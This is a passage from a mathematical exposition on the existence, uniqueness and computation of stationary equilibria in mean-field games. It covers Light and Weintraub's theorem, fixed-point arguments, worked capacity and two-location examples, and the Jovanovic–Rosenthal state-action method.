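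Types allow players to differ in what they want, but they all still face the same population. Amini, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time*, let players also differ in whom they interact with. Players carry labels $u \in [0,1]$, and a graphon, a symmetric measurable function $G$ from $[0,1]^2$ to $[0,1]$, specifies how strongly players $u$ and $v$ interact. Graphons arise as limits of large dense networks. Player $u$ responds to a weighted average of the others' states and actions,

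$$Z^u_t = \int_0^1 G(u,v) \sum_x \varphi^u_t\big(x, \pi^v_t(x)\big)\,\mu^v_t(x)\,dv,$$

where $\mu^v_t$ is the distribution of the state of player $v$, $\pi^v_t$ is her strategy and $\varphi$ describes the interaction. In an equilibrium, almost every player's strategy is optimal given her own path of averages, and the strategies generate those averages. The model avoids the measurability problem because its basic object is the function $v \mapsto \mu^v_t$, which assigns a distribution to each label, and not the realised states.

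The existence theorem covers a finite horizon, finitely many states and actions in a closed bounded interval. Rewards must be concave enough in the action for the best action to be unique. The proof nests one fixed-point argument inside another. Given the value functions and the distributions $\mu^v_t$, the averages depend on the actions and the best actions depend on the averages. Amini and colleagues solve for the averages with Banach's theorem, which requires this feedback to be weak enough that $L_\varphi \|G\|_2 L_{a,Z} < 1$, where $L_\varphi$ bounds the effect of actions on $\varphi$ and $L_{a,Z}$ the effect of the average on the best action. If players interact only through their states, $L_\varphi = 0$ and the condition always holds. Schauder's theorem then yields the value functions and distributions.

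With a continuum of labels, compactness is a problem even when there are only finitely many states, because a bounded set of functions of $u$ need not be compact in $L^2$. Three of the seven assumptions restore compactness by limiting how quickly $G$, $\varphi$, payoffs, transitions and initial distributions can change with the label. These assumptions exclude a model with two equal groups of players and interaction strength 1 within a group and 0.2 across groups, because $G(u,\cdot)$ jumps by 0.8 in the $L^2$ norm at the boundary between the groups. The theorem does not apply to this case as it stands, but a model with two types and two population distributions handles it directly.

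An equilibrium requires optimality only for almost every player, so it implies nothing about the player at one particular label, such as $u = 0.3$, because we can change the strategies on any set of labels of length zero without affecting the averages. To compare the model with a game of $N$ players at the labels $1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$, we must first choose a version of the equilibrium strategies that is optimal and regular at those points. Amini and colleagues note that an arbitrary measurable version need not be.

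## Compact state spaces with a unique best action: the basic proof

An existence proof is simplest when the state space is compact and a player never has more than one best action. The set $\mathcal{P}(X)$ is then compact and $\Phi$ is an ordinary function, so the only hard step is proving that $\Phi$ is continuous. Light and Weintraub prove existence for this case. In each of the harder cases, some step of their argument fails.

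### The theorem

Light and Weintraub assume that

- $X$ is a compact metric space;
- each $\Gamma(x)$ is nonempty and compact, and $\Gamma$ is continuous, meaning that if $x_n \to x$, then actions $a_n \in \Gamma(x_n)$ always have a subsequence with a limit in $\Gamma(x)$, and every action in $\Gamma(x)$ is the limit of some such sequence;
- the payoff $r(x,a,\mu)$ is bounded and continuous in all three arguments together, with weak convergence for $\mu$;
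- the next state is $w(x,a,\mu,\zeta)$, where $w$ is continuous and the private shock $\zeta$ takes finitely many values with fixed probabilities;
- for every $x$ and $\mu$, exactly one action $g(x,\mu)$ attains the maximum in the Bellman equation.

Under these assumptions a stationary equilibrium exists.

If $X$ is finite or countable, the assumption that $w$ is continuous prevents $w$ from depending on $\mu$, because $\mathcal{P}(X)$ is connected and a countable metric space has no connected subset with more than one point. The epidemic game, in which the infection probability is $0.8i$, therefore violates this assumption. But the proof below uses only a weaker condition, which the epidemic game satisfies and which we call weak continuity of the kernel: whenever $(x_n,a_n,\mu_n) \to (x,a,\mu)$, the distributions $p(\cdot \mid x_n,a_n,\mu_n)$ converge weakly to $p(\cdot \mid x,a,\mu)$.

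### The proof

The proof needs a lemma about integrals in which both the function and the distribution change. We say that functions $k_n$ converge continuously to $k$ if, for every sequence of points $x_n$ with a limit $x$, the values $k_n(x_n)$ tend to $k(x)$.

**Lemma.** If the $k_n$ are uniformly bounded and converge continuously to $k$, and $\mu_n \to \mu$ weakly, then $\int k_n\,d\mu_n \to \int k\,d\mu$.

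Light and Weintraub take the lemma from a more general theorem that Serfozo published in 1982. On a compact space with $k$ continuous, which is all we need here, it has a short proof. First, $k_n \to k$ uniformly. Otherwise there would be an $\varepsilon > 0$ and points $x_n$ with $|k_n(x_n) - k(x_n)| \ge \varepsilon$ for infinitely many $n$. Some subsequence of the $x_n$ would converge to a point $x$, and along it both $k_n(x_n)$ and $k(x_n)$ would tend to $k(x)$, a contradiction. The lemma then follows from

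$$\left|\int k_n\,d\mu_n - \int k\,d\mu\right| \le \sup_x |k_n(x)-k(x)| + \left|\int k\,d\mu_n - \int k\,d\mu\right|.$$

Convergence of $k_n(x)$ at each fixed $x$ does not guarantee that $\int k_n\,d\mu_n$ converges to the integral of the limit function. In an example from Feinberg, Kasyanov and Liang (2019), *Fatou's Lemma in Its Classic Form and Lebesgue's Convergence Theorems*, $\mu_n$ is uniform on $[0,1/n]$ and $k_n(x) = \min(nx,1)$. The distributions converge to $\delta_0$, and $k_n(x)$ converges to 0 at $x=0$ and to 1 everywhere else. But $\int k_n\,d\mu_n = 1/2$ for every $n$, while the integral of the limit function under $\delta_0$ is 0. The integrals fail to converge to 0 because $k_n$ becomes steeper near 0, where the mass concentrates. The same could happen with strategies that react more and more sharply to the player's own state as $n$ grows.

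*The value function is continuous.* For a function $f$ on $X \times \mathcal{P}(X)$, let

$$h_f(x,a,\mu) = r(x,a,\mu) + \beta\int_X f(y,\mu)\,p(dy \mid x,a,\mu), \qquad (Tf)(x,\mu) = \max_{a\in\Gamma(x)} h_f(x,a,\mu).$$

If $f$ is continuous, so is $h_f$, by the lemma applied to the functions $f(\cdot,\mu_n)$ and the distributions $p(\cdot \mid x_n,a_n,\mu_n)$. The maximum theorem then implies that $Tf$ is continuous. To prove this directly, let $(x_n,\mu_n) \to (x,\mu)$ and let $a_n$ be a best action at $(x_n,\mu_n)$. A subsequence of the $a_n$ converges to some $a \in \Gamma(x)$. Any action $b \in \Gamma(x)$ is the limit of actions $b_n \in \Gamma(x_n)$, and taking limits in $h_f(x_n,a_n,\mu_n) \ge h_f(x_n,b_n,\mu_n)$ along the subsequence gives $h_f(x,a,\mu) \ge h_f(x,b,\mu)$. So $a$ is a best action at $(x,\mu)$, and the maximum values converge along the subsequence to the maximum value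 at $(x,\mu)$. The same argument shows that every subsequence has a further subsequence with this limit, so the whole sequence of maximum values converges to it.

The operator $T$ is a contraction with factor $\beta$, so $T^n 0$ converges uniformly to the value function $V$. Each $T^n 0$ is continuous, so $V$ is continuous as a uniform limit of continuous functions.

*The best action is continuous.* The same argument with $f = V$ shows that the limit $a$ is a best action at $(x,\mu)$. There is only one, so $a = g(x,\mu)$, and hence $g(x_n,\mu_n) \to g(x,\mu)$. The proof uses uniqueness only here. With several best actions, the argument shows only that limits of best actions are best actions.

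*The map $\Phi$ is continuous.* For a continuous function $f$ on $X$, the definition of $\Phi$ gives

$$\int_X f\,d\Phi(\mu) = \int_X k_\mu(x)\,\mu(dx), \qquad k_\mu(x) = \int_X f(y)\,p(dy \mid x, g(x,\mu),\mu).$$

Let $\mu_n \to \mu$ and $x_n \to x$. Then $g(x_n,\mu_n) \to g(x,\mu)$, and weak continuity of the kernel gives $k_{\mu_n}(x_n) \to k_\mu(x)$. The functions $k_{\mu_n}$ are bounded by the maximum of $|f|$, so the lemma applies and $\int f\,d\Phi(\mu_n) \to \int f\,d\Phi(\mu)$. Since $f$ was arbitrary, $\Phi(\mu_n) \to \Phi(\mu)$ weakly.

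*A fixed point exists.* Because $X$ is compact, $\mathcal{P}(X)$ is compact under weak convergence. It is also convex and nonempty, so the Schauder–Tychonoff theorem gives a $\mu$ with $\Phi(\mu) = \mu$, and $(g(\cdot,\mu),\mu)$ is a stationary equilibrium. $\square$

If payoffs depend on the others' actions as well as their states, as in a model of competitive advertising, $\mu$ becomes a distribution on $X \times A$. The map moves the states forward one period and pairs each new state $y$ with the action $g(y,\mu)$. Light and Weintraub show that the same proof works if $A$ is compact.

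The lemma remains true when $X$ is not compact. Feinberg and colleagues state a version for any metric space, in which the $k_n$ may be unbounded if their large values contribute little to the integrals, in the sense that

$$\lim_{K\to\infty}\limsup_{n\to\infty}\int |k_n|\,\mathbf{1}\{|k_n|\ge K\}\,d\mu_n = 0.$$

Continuous convergence is also needed only at $\mu$-almost every $x$. The main difficulty on an unbounded state space is therefore finding a compact set of distributions for the last step.

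### Why the map moves the population by only one period

The proof does not require the players' states to settle down in the long run. A proof based on long-run distributions would have to address whether they do, because it sends $\mu$ to the invariant distribution of a player's Markov chain when she faces $\mu$ forever. This defines a function only if each of these chains has exactly one invariant distribution.

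That fails in the following example, which has two states, 0 and 1. Players have no choices to make, and $m$ is the share of players in state 1. A player in state 0 moves to 1 with probability $\max(1/2 - m, 0)$, and a player in state 1 moves to 0 with probability $\max(m-1/2,0)$. If we hold $m$ fixed below $1/2$, every player ends up in state 1. If we hold it fixed above $1/2$, every player ends up in state 0. The long-run share therefore jumps from 1 to 0 at $m = 1/2$, where nobody moves and every distribution is invariant. The one-step map sends $m$ to $m + (1-m)(1/2-m)$ below $1/2$ and to $m - m(m-1/2)$ above it. It is continuous, and its only fixed point is $m = 1/2$.

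We can fix the long-run map by sending $\mu$ to the whole set of invariant distributions, as Adlakha and colleagues do. This set is nonempty and convex, and the correspondence has a closed graph by the lemma, so the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem applies. This gives the same conclusion but requires a more advanced theorem.

### Conditions that make the best action unique

The assumption that the best action is unique concerns the solution of the player's problem, which we don't know in advance. Light and Weintraub therefore give conditions on payoffs and transitions that are meant to imply it, for $X$ a convex subset of $\mathbb{R}^n$:

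- $r$ is concave in $(x,a)$, strictly concave in $a$ and increasing in $x$;
- $w$ is concave in $(x,a)$ and increasing in $x$ for each value of the shock;
- $\Gamma(x)$ is convex and grows with $x$, so that a player in a higher state can do everything that a player in a lower state can.

The idea is to show that the operator $T$ preserves concavity. If $f$ is concave and increasing in the state, then $f(w(x,a,\mu,\zeta),\mu)$ is increasing in $x$ and concave in $(x,a)$. Adding the payoff gives a function $h_f$ that is concave in $(x,a)$, and maximising over $a$ should leave a concave function of $x$. It would follow that $V$ is concave, so $h_V$ is strictly concave in $a$ and has a single maximiser in the convex set $\Gamma(x)$.

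The maximisation step has a gap. It is valid if the graph of $\Gamma$ is convex, meaning that if $a$ is available at $x$ and $a'$ at $x'$, then any mixture of $a$ and $a'$ is available at the same mixture of $x$ and $x'$. Convexity of each $\Gamma(x)$ separately is not enough. Suppose that states lie in $[0,1]$ and that a player invests $a_1 \in [0,1]$ and consumes $a_2 \in [0,x^2]$. Her payoff is $a_2 - a_2^2/10 - a_1^2/10 - (0.105+m)a_1$, where $m$ is the average state. Her next state is $a_1$ or 0 with probability $1/2$ each, and $\beta = 0.9$. All the listed conditions hold. It is best to consume $x^2$, so $V(x) = x^2 - x^4/10$ plus a constant, which is not concave. The net gain from investing $a_1$ is

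$$0.35\,a_1^2 - 0.045\,a_1^4 - (0.105+m)\,a_1.$$

This is convex on $[0,1]$, so the best investment is 0 or 1. It is 1 if $m < 0.2$, but if everyone invests 1, half of the players are in state 1 and $m = 0.5$. It is 0 if $m > 0.2$, but if nobody invests, $m = 0$. A stationary equilibrium must therefore have $m = 0.2$, where investing 0 and investing 1 are equally good. A pure strategy can then make the choice depend only on whether the player is in state 0 or state 1, and the resulting stationary shares in state 1 are 0, $1/3$ and $1/2$. None of these is 0.2, so there is no stationary equilibrium in pure strategies.

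We can fix this by assuming that the graph of $\Gamma$ is convex. This holds if the action set is the same in every state, as in Light and Weintraub's capacity model, or if $\Gamma(x) = [0,\gamma(x)]$ with $\gamma$ concave. If $w$ is linear in $(x,a)$, we can drop the assumptions that $r$ and $w$ increase with $x$, because a concave function of a linear function is concave.

### A worked example

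The following model is a simplified form of capacity competition. A firm with capacity $x \in [0,40]$ invests $a \in [0,18]$ and earns

$$P(m)\,x - \frac{a^2}{2}, \qquad P(m) = \max(13-m,\,0),$$

where $m = \int x\,\mu(dx)$ is the average capacity. Its next capacity is $x/2 + a + z$, where $z$ is 0 or 2 with probability $1/2$ each, independently across firms and periods. The discount factor is 0.8.

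The theorem applies. The next capacity is at most $20 + 18 + 2 = 40$, so firms stay in the compact state space. The function $x$ is bounded and continuous on $[0,40]$, so $m$ is continuous in $\mu$ under weak convergence. The payoff is strictly concave in $a$, the transition is linear and the action set is constant.

In other models the bound on states has to come from depreciation. In Light and Weintraub's capacity model the next state is $((1-\delta)x + k(a))\zeta$. If the largest shock $\bar\zeta$ satisfies $(1-\delta)\bar\zeta < 1$ and $\bar a$ is the largest investment, no firm can grow beyond

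$$\bar x = \frac{k(\bar a)\,\bar\zeta}{1-(1-\delta)\bar\zeta}$$

once it is below that level. With $\delta = 0.2$, $\bar\zeta = 1.1$ and $k(\bar a) = 3$, this gives $\bar x = 27.5$.

To find the best investment, try a value function $V(x) = \alpha x + b$. The Bellman equation becomes

$$\alpha x + b = \max_a\left[P x - \frac{a^2}{2} + 0.8\left(\alpha\left(\frac{x}{2} + a + 1\right) + b\right)\right].$$

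Comparing the coefficients of $x$ gives $\alpha = P + 0.4\alpha$, so $\alpha = 5P/3$. The first-order condition gives $a = 0.8\alpha = 4P/3$, which is at most 17.33 and therefore feasible. A unit of capacity is worth the same to every firm, so all firms invest the same amount.

If everyone invests $a$, average capacity is constant when $m = m/2 + a + 1$, that is, when $m = 2 + 2a$. Substituting $a = 4(13-m)/3$ gives $m = 10$, so $P = 3$ and $a = 4$. A price of $P = 0$ would give $a = 0$ and $m = 2$, but the price at $m = 2$ is 11, so there is no other solution. The value function is $V(x) = 5x + 60$, which we can check by computing $3x - 8 + 0.8\,(5(x/2+5)+60) = 5x + 60$.

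The equilibrium distribution is uniform on $[8,12]$. If $x$ is uniform on $[8,12]$, then $x/2 + 4$ is uniform on $[8,10]$. Half of the firms stay there, and the other half receive the shock of 2 and move to $[10,12]$, where they are also uniform. The density on both intervals is $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$, which is the density of the uniform distribution on $[8,12]$.

The example also shows why weak convergence is the right notion. If all firms start at 10 and always invest 4, they occupy $2^t$ separate points after $t$ periods. These points fill $[8,12]$ more and more evenly, so the distribution of firms converges weakly to the uniform distribution. In total variation it never gets closer, because a finite set of points has probability zero under the uniform distribution.

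### Existence without convergence

One might hope to find the equilibrium by repeated substitution. Conjecture an average capacity $m$, let firms respond to it, compute the average capacity that results in the long run, and take this as the next conjecture. The new conjecture is

$$L(m) = 2 + \tfrac{8}{3}\max(13-m,\,0).$$

If we start at 2, the price is 11, firms invest 14.67 and average capacity settles at 31.33. At that level the price is 0, nobody invests and capacity falls back to 2. The conjectures alternate between 2 and 31.33 forever. The slope of $L$ at the equilibrium is $-8/3$, so an error more than doubles every round, and every starting point other than 10 ends in this cycle.

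The one-step map does better. For $m \le 13$, it sends an average capacity of $m$ to $m/2 + 4(13-m)/3 + 1$, which has slope $-5/6$, and the averages converge to 10 from any starting distribution. But this convergence depends on the parameters. If the price is $\max(23 - 2m, 0)$ instead, and the bounds on actions and states are raised to 31 and 66, the price at $m = 10$ is still 3, so the equilibrium is the same, but the slope of the one-step map is now $-13/6$. The table shows the average capacity in successive rounds when we start at 9.

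| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run map, price $13-m$ | 9 | 12.67 | 2.89 | 28.96 | 2 | 31.33 | 2 |
| One-step map, price $13-m$ | 9 | 10.83 | 9.31 | 10.58 | 9.52 | 10.40 | 9.67 |
| One-step map, price $23-2m$ | 9 | 12.17 | 7.08 | 16.32 | 9.16 | 11.82 | 6.91 |

Existence holds in all three cases because the proof uses only continuity and compactness. Banach's theorem would also imply convergence, which fails in the first and third cases, so it cannot apply there in any metric on the relevant set. Even in the second case, it does not apply with the most natural metric, the average distance firms must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if one population has all firms at 10 and another has 1% of them at 20 instead, the distance between the two is 0.10, but one application of $\Phi$ increases it to 0.18.

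The two existence theorems of Guo and Laurière for games with finitely many states, actions and periods differ in the same way. Their Banach theorem requires $L_{\mathrm{EMF}}L_{\mathrm{BR}} < 1$. Here $L_{\mathrm{BR}}$ bounds how strongly the best strategy responds to the population path, and $L_{\mathrm{EMF}}$ bounds how strongly the path responds to the strategy. For the second constant they use

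$$L_{\mathrm{EMF}} = \sum_{k=0}^{T}\left(L_P + |S||A|\right)^k,$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $T$ is the last period and $L_P$ measures how much transitions depend on the population. With two states, two actions, $T = 10$ and $L_P = 0$, this is about 1.4 million, so the best strategy could hardly react to the population at all. With finitely many actions, as we saw, a unique best strategy cannot react even slightly. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that if players select from a finite set of strategies, the equilibrium map is either constant or not Lipschitz continuous, and so not a contraction. Guo and Laurière's Kakutani theorem needs continuity but no such bound.

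The population distribution can fail to converge even without strategic behaviour. Light (2025), in *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions*, gives an example with two states and a single action, in which the probability of moving to state 1 equals the share of players in state 2. If a share $\alpha$ starts in state 1, the share there alternates between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, so only $\alpha = 1/2$ is stationary. Averaging each new distribution with the old one helps in some models, but Light notes that for any fixed weight there are two-state models in which it fails.

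Light's own method applies when the population matters only through a single number, as it does in the capacity example. In that example, $L(m) - m$ is continuous, positive at $m = 0$ and negative at $m = 40$, so it has a zero in between. Bisection finds it however steep $L$ is. Light extends the method to several aggregate variables by searching over a grid.

Another remedy is to smooth the players' choices. If we add $\lambda$ times the entropy of a player's randomisation to her payoff, the best randomised choice is unique and varies continuously with the population even when there are finitely many actions, so the argument of this section applies. By Light's bound, a player who follows the smoothed strategy loses at most $\lambda \log A_{\max}/(1-\beta)$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of available actions. With 10 actions, $\beta = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the bound is 0.23.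 Repeated substitution may need much more smoothing to converge than an equilibrium needs to exist. Suppose players choose between two roads, a share $q$ takes the first, and its advantage is $K(1/2 - q)$. The smoothed response has slope $-K/(4\lambda)$ at $q = 1/2$, so repeated substitution converges only if $\lambda > K/4$, whereas a smoothed equilibrium exists for every $\lambda > 0$.

### What "countable" covers

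Light and Weintraub write that their theorem includes countable state spaces. This is true if the space is compact, as $\{0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots\}$ is. An infinite set of isolated points, such as the nonnegative integers, is not compact.

We can make the nonnegative integers compact by adding a state $\infty$ and measuring the distance between $x$ and $y$ as $|1/(1+x) - 1/(1+y)|$, with $1/(1+\infty) = 0$. Large integers are then close to $\infty$. For the theorem to apply, payoffs, action sets and transition probabilities must have limits as $x \to \infty$, and payoffs and transitions must be continuous in distributions that may put mass on $\infty$. A payoff of $x/(x+1)$ is acceptable, but a payoff of $x$ is not, nor is one that alternates between even and odd states. A price cannot depend on the average state, but it can depend on the average of a bounded function of the state that converges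 as $x \to \infty$.

Even then the equilibrium may lie outside the original model. Suppose again that every player moves up one state per period, and let the payoff be $x/(x+1)$. No stationary distribution exists on the integers. With $\infty$ included, a player at $\infty$ stays there, and the theorem gives the equilibrium $\delta_\infty$, in which every player is at $\infty$ and earns 1. A proof for the integers must therefore also show that the equilibrium puts no mass on $\infty$.

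It is sometimes easy to show that the stationary distribution has no mass at $\infty$. Light and Weintraub study an online market in which a seller leaves with a fixed probability after each review, and a new seller with no reviews takes her place. They cap the number of reviews to keep the state space compact. If the state is just the number of reviews and the probability of leaving is 0.1, a seller at $\infty$ stays there with probability 0.9, and nobody reaches $\infty$ from a finite number of reviews. The stationary mass at $\infty$ must therefore equal 0.9 times itself, so it is zero. The stationary share of sellers with $n$ reviews is $0.1 \times 0.9^n$, and no cap is needed here.

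### Uniqueness

The existence theorem does not exclude several equilibria, and the epidemic game has two when distancing costs 0.7. Light and Weintraub also prove a uniqueness theorem, for which they need an order on the states. Say that one distribution dominates another if it gives every increasing function at least as high an average. Suppose that the best action is unique and that we can rank all population distributions so that a dominating distribution never ranks lower, and equally ranked distributions lead to the same payoffs and transitions. There is then at most one stationary equilibrium if, when players act optimally,

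- a player in a higher state has a dominating distribution over next states;
- a player who faces a higher-ranked population has a dominated distribution over next states;
- for each fixed population, a player's chain has a single invariant distribution and converges weakly to it from any starting point.

Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be equilibria, with $\mu_2$ ranked at least as high as $\mu_1$. Start two players from the same state, one facing $\mu_1$ forever and the other facing $\mu_2$ forever. By the first two conditions, the distribution of the first player's state dominates that of the second player's in every period. By the third condition, these distributions converge to $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Limits preserve dominance, so $\mu_1$ dominates $\mu_2$. Then $\mu_1$ also ranks at least as high as $\mu_2$, so the two rank equally. Players therefore face the same problem in both equilibria and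 follow the same chain, which has only one invariant distribution. Hence $\mu_1 = \mu_2$.

In the capacity example, we rank populations by average capacity. The next capacity is $x/2 + 4P(m)/3 + z$, which increases with $x$ and decreases with $m$. For fixed $m$, the influence of the initial capacity halves every period, so the chain converges to the uniform distribution on $[2a, 2a+4]$ from any starting point. All the conditions hold, so the equilibrium with the uniform distribution on $[8,12]$ is unique. The conditions also hold for the steeper price $23-2m$, so repeated substitution can fail to find an equilibrium even when it is unique.

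The epidemic game fails the second condition. When a larger share of the population is infected, a player who socialises is more likely to be infected in the next period, so her distribution moves in the same direction as the population's.

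## Allowing randomised strategies when the best action is not unique

When several actions can be best, $\Phi(\mu)$ is the set of distributions that can arise one period later when everyone uses the same best strategy. The Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem requires these sets to be convex, but they often are not if only pure strategies are allowed.

### Two locations

Suppose that a share $s_0$ of the players is in location 0 and the remaining share $s_1 = 1 - s_0$ is in location 1. A player in location 0 receives $-2s_0$ this period, and a player in location 1 receives $-s_1$. Each player then chooses a location for the next period. She reaches it with probability 0.8 and ends up in the other with probability 0.2, wherever she is now.

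Since her current location does not affect where she can go, the difference in value between the two locations is just the difference in current payoffs, $-2s_0 + s_1 = 1 - 3s_0$. She prefers location 0 if $s_0 < 1/3$ and location 1 if $s_0 > 1/3$. In the first case everyone chooses 0 and the share there becomes 0.8, and in the second it becomes 0.2, so neither can be stationary. At $s_0 = 1/3$ players are indifferent, and all four pure strategies are optimal:

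| Choice in location 0 | Choice in location 1 | Share in location 0 next period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

So $\Phi(1/3) = \{0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8\}$. The point $1/3$ lies in the gap between $0.2$ and $0.4$, and no pure stationary equilibrium exists. The graph of $\Phi$ is closed, so convexity is the only condition that fails.

There is still no equilibrium in pure strategies if the population can change over time. Today's choice affects tomorrow's reward, so players are willing to choose different locations only if the share of players in location 0 tomorrow is exactly $1/3$. If they all choose the same location, tomorrow's share makes the other one better. Exactly $2/9$ of the players must therefore choose location 0 at every date, because $0.2 + 0.6 \times 2/9 = 1/3$. But from the second date on, the share in location 0 is $1/3$, so under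 a pure strategy the share choosing location 0 is 0, $1/3$, $2/3$ or 1, never $2/9$.

With randomised strategies, $\Phi(1/3)$ is the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.8, which contains $1/3$. If every player chooses location 0 with probability $2/9$, wherever she is, the share stays at $1/3$, and this is a stationary equilibrium.

### What to mix

Even with randomisation, the set of strategies that are optimal from the starting state need not be convex when strategies are averaged state by state. Suppose that a player first goes left or right, and on either side can then take a good action, which pays 1, or a bad one, which pays 0. One optimal strategy goes left and takes the good action there, but would take the bad action on the right. Another goes right and takes the good action there, but would take the bad action on the left. Both earn 1. Their average takes the good action only half the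 time on whichever side it reaches, so it earns $1/2$. In their Kakutani proof for finite models, Guo and Laurière avoid this problem by admitting only strategies that choose best actions in every state, whether or not players reach it. Averages of such strategies also choose best actions in every state.

If instead half of the players follow the first strategy and half follow the second, everyone earns 1. This mixes the joint distributions of states and actions, which preserves optimality without any condition on unreached states.

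With a continuum of states, compactness is another reason to work with state-action distributions. Let the state $x$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, and let the strategy $g_n$ choose the $n$-th binary digit of $x$. Every subsequence of these strategies diverges at almost every state, but the distribution of $(x, g_n(x))$ converges weakly to one in which the action is a fair coin flip, independent of the state. This limit is randomised, so the state-action distributions of pure strategies do not form a closed set.

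With finitely many states, either object can be used. For instance, *A Link between Sequential Semi-anonymous Nonatomic Games and their Large Finite Counterparts* (2015) applies the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem to pairs of a state distribution and a randomised strategy.

### The argument of Jovanovic and Rosenthal

The idea of looking for a fixed point among state-action distributions comes from *Anonymous Sequential Games* (Jovanovic and Rosenthal, working paper 1986, published 1988). Bergin and Bernhardt (1989) describe that paper as proving existence when the aggregate distribution evolves deterministically, and they extend the result to aggregate shocks. Saldi and colleagues apply the method to population paths, with one state-action distribution for each date. The version below proves that a stationary equilibrium exists under the assumptions for compact state spaces, with a weakly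 continuous kernel, and does not require the best action to be unique.

Let $G$ be the set of pairs $(x,a)$ with $a \in \Gamma(x)$. It is compact because $X$ is compact and $\Gamma$ is continuous with compact values, so $\mathcal{P}(G)$ is compact and convex. For $\tau \in \mathcal{P}(G)$, let $\tau_X$ be the distribution of states under $\tau$. Define the loss from taking action $a$ in state $x$ as

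$$\ell(x,a,\mu) = V(x,\mu) - r(x,a,\mu) - \beta\int_X V(y,\mu)\,p(dy \mid x,a,\mu).$$

The loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $a$ is a best action. It is also continuous, because the proof that $V$ is continuous did not use uniqueness. Now let $\Psi(\tau)$ be the set of all $\tau' \in \mathcal{P}(G)$ such that

- (consistency) $\tau'_X(B) = \int_G p(B \mid x,a,\tau_X)\,\tau(dx,da)$ for every measurable $B \subseteq X$;
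- (optimality) $\int_G \ell(x,a,\tau_X)\,\tau'(dx,da) = 0$.

The first condition requires the new distribution of states to be the one that the old states and actions produce. The second requires players in the new states to take only actions that are best against $\tau_X$.

*The values are convex.* For fixed $\tau$, the right-hand side of the consistency condition is a fixed number for each $B$, and $\ell(\cdot,\cdot,\tau_X)$ is a fixed function. Both conditions are therefore linear in $\tau'$, so if two distributions satisfy them, every mixture of the two does too. The conditions are not linear in $\tau$, which enters the kernel and the value function, but the fixed-point theorem does not require that. If we wrote the conditions in terms of a strategy $\pi$ and a distribution of states $\mu$, they would contain the product $\pi(a \mid x)\,\mu(x)$, which is not linear in the pair $(\pi,\mu)$.

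*The values are nonempty.* Consistency restricts only the distribution of states, and optimality restricts only which actions go with each state, so a distribution can satisfy both. Let $\nu$ be the distribution of states that consistency prescribes. If $\nu$ has finite support, we choose a best action at each point of the support and obtain a member of $\Psi(\tau)$. Otherwise, let $\nu_n$ be distributions with finite support that converge weakly to $\nu$, and construct $\tau'_n$ from $\nu_n$ in the same way. Some subsequence converges to a distribution $\tau'$, whose states have distribution $\nu$. Each $\tau'_n$ has zero expected loss, so $\tau'$ does too, because $\ell$ is continuous and bounded on $G$.

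Saldi and colleagues do not prove this step but refer to Jovanovic and Rosenthal.

*The graph is closed.* Let $\tau_n \to \tau$ and $\tau'_n \to \tau'$ with $\tau'_n \in \Psi(\tau_n)$. For a continuous function $f$ on $X$, consistency gives

$$\int_X f\,d\tau'_{n,X} = \int_G \left[\int_X f(y)\,p(dy \mid x,a,\tau_{n,X})\right]\tau_n(dx,da).$$

The functions in brackets converge continuously because the kernel is weakly continuous, so the lemma on varying functions and distributions gives consistency in the limit. The functions $\ell(\cdot,\cdot,\tau_{n,X})$ also converge continuously, so the expected loss under $\tau'$ is zero by the same lemma. This step is harder on an unbounded state space.

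*A fixed point is an equilibrium.* The Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives a $\tau$ with $\tau \in \Psi(\tau)$. Let $\mu = \tau_X$, and let $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ be the conditional distribution of the action given the state, so that $\tau(dx,da) = \mu(dx)\,\pi(da \mid x)$. With finitely many states and actions, $\pi(a \mid x) = \tau(x,a)/\mu(x)$ wherever $\mu(x) > 0$. Consistency makes $\mu$ stationary under $\pi$, and zero expected loss means that $\pi$ chooses best actions at $\mu$-almost every state. At the remaining states we can replace $\pi$ by any measurable choice of best actions without affecting the population. By the Bellman equation, $\pi$ is then optimal from every state. $\square$

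In the two-location game, the equilibrium with probability $2/9$ corresponds to the following distribution.

| | Chooses 0 | Chooses 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In location 0 | 2/27 | 7/27 | 1/3 |
| In location 1 | 4/27 | 14/27 | 2/3 |

If payoffs or transitions also depend on other players' actions, we replace $\tau_X$ by $\tau$ in the kernel, the payoff and the value function, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. In continuous time, the same device is called relaxed controls.

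The optimality condition tests only one-period deviations. *Dynamic Population Games* shows that these are enough to check in its finite model, and uses this result to turn stationary equilibria into Nash equilibria of an ordinary population game. Guo and Laurière use linearity to compute equilibria. For a fixed population path over a finite horizon, the best state-action distributions solve a linear programme, and a player's shortfall from the optimum is the sum of each state-action pair's probability times its loss. Finding an equilibrium then means minimising a function that measures violations of consistency and optimality, and an equilibrium exists exactly when the minimum is zero. The function is generally not convex, so a search may stop at a local minimum above zero.

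### Who randomises

Like Mas-Colell's distributions, a state-action distribution does not specify which players take which action. In the two-location game, suppose that $2/9$ of the players always choose location 0 and the others always choose location 1. Nobody randomises, everybody is indifferent, and the share in location 0 is $2/9 \times 0.8 + 7/9 \times 0.2 = 1/3$, so this is also an equilibrium.

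Its state-action distribution differs from the one in the table. Players who always choose location 0 are usually there, so $8/15$ of the players in location 0 choose location 0, but only $1/15$ of those in location 1 do. If every player instead chose location 0 with these probabilities, the population path would be the same. Saldi and colleagues prove more generally that, for any strategy that depends on a player's past states and actions, some randomised strategy that depends only on the date and the current state produces the same population path.

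More generally, if players choose location 0 with probability $q_0$ in location 0 and $q_1$ in location 1, the share $1/3$ is stationary whenever $q_0 + 2q_1 = 2/3$. The game therefore has infinitely many stationary equilibria with the same population distribution. In one of them, players in location 1 always choose location 1, and only players in location 0 randomise, choosing location 0 with probability $2/3$.

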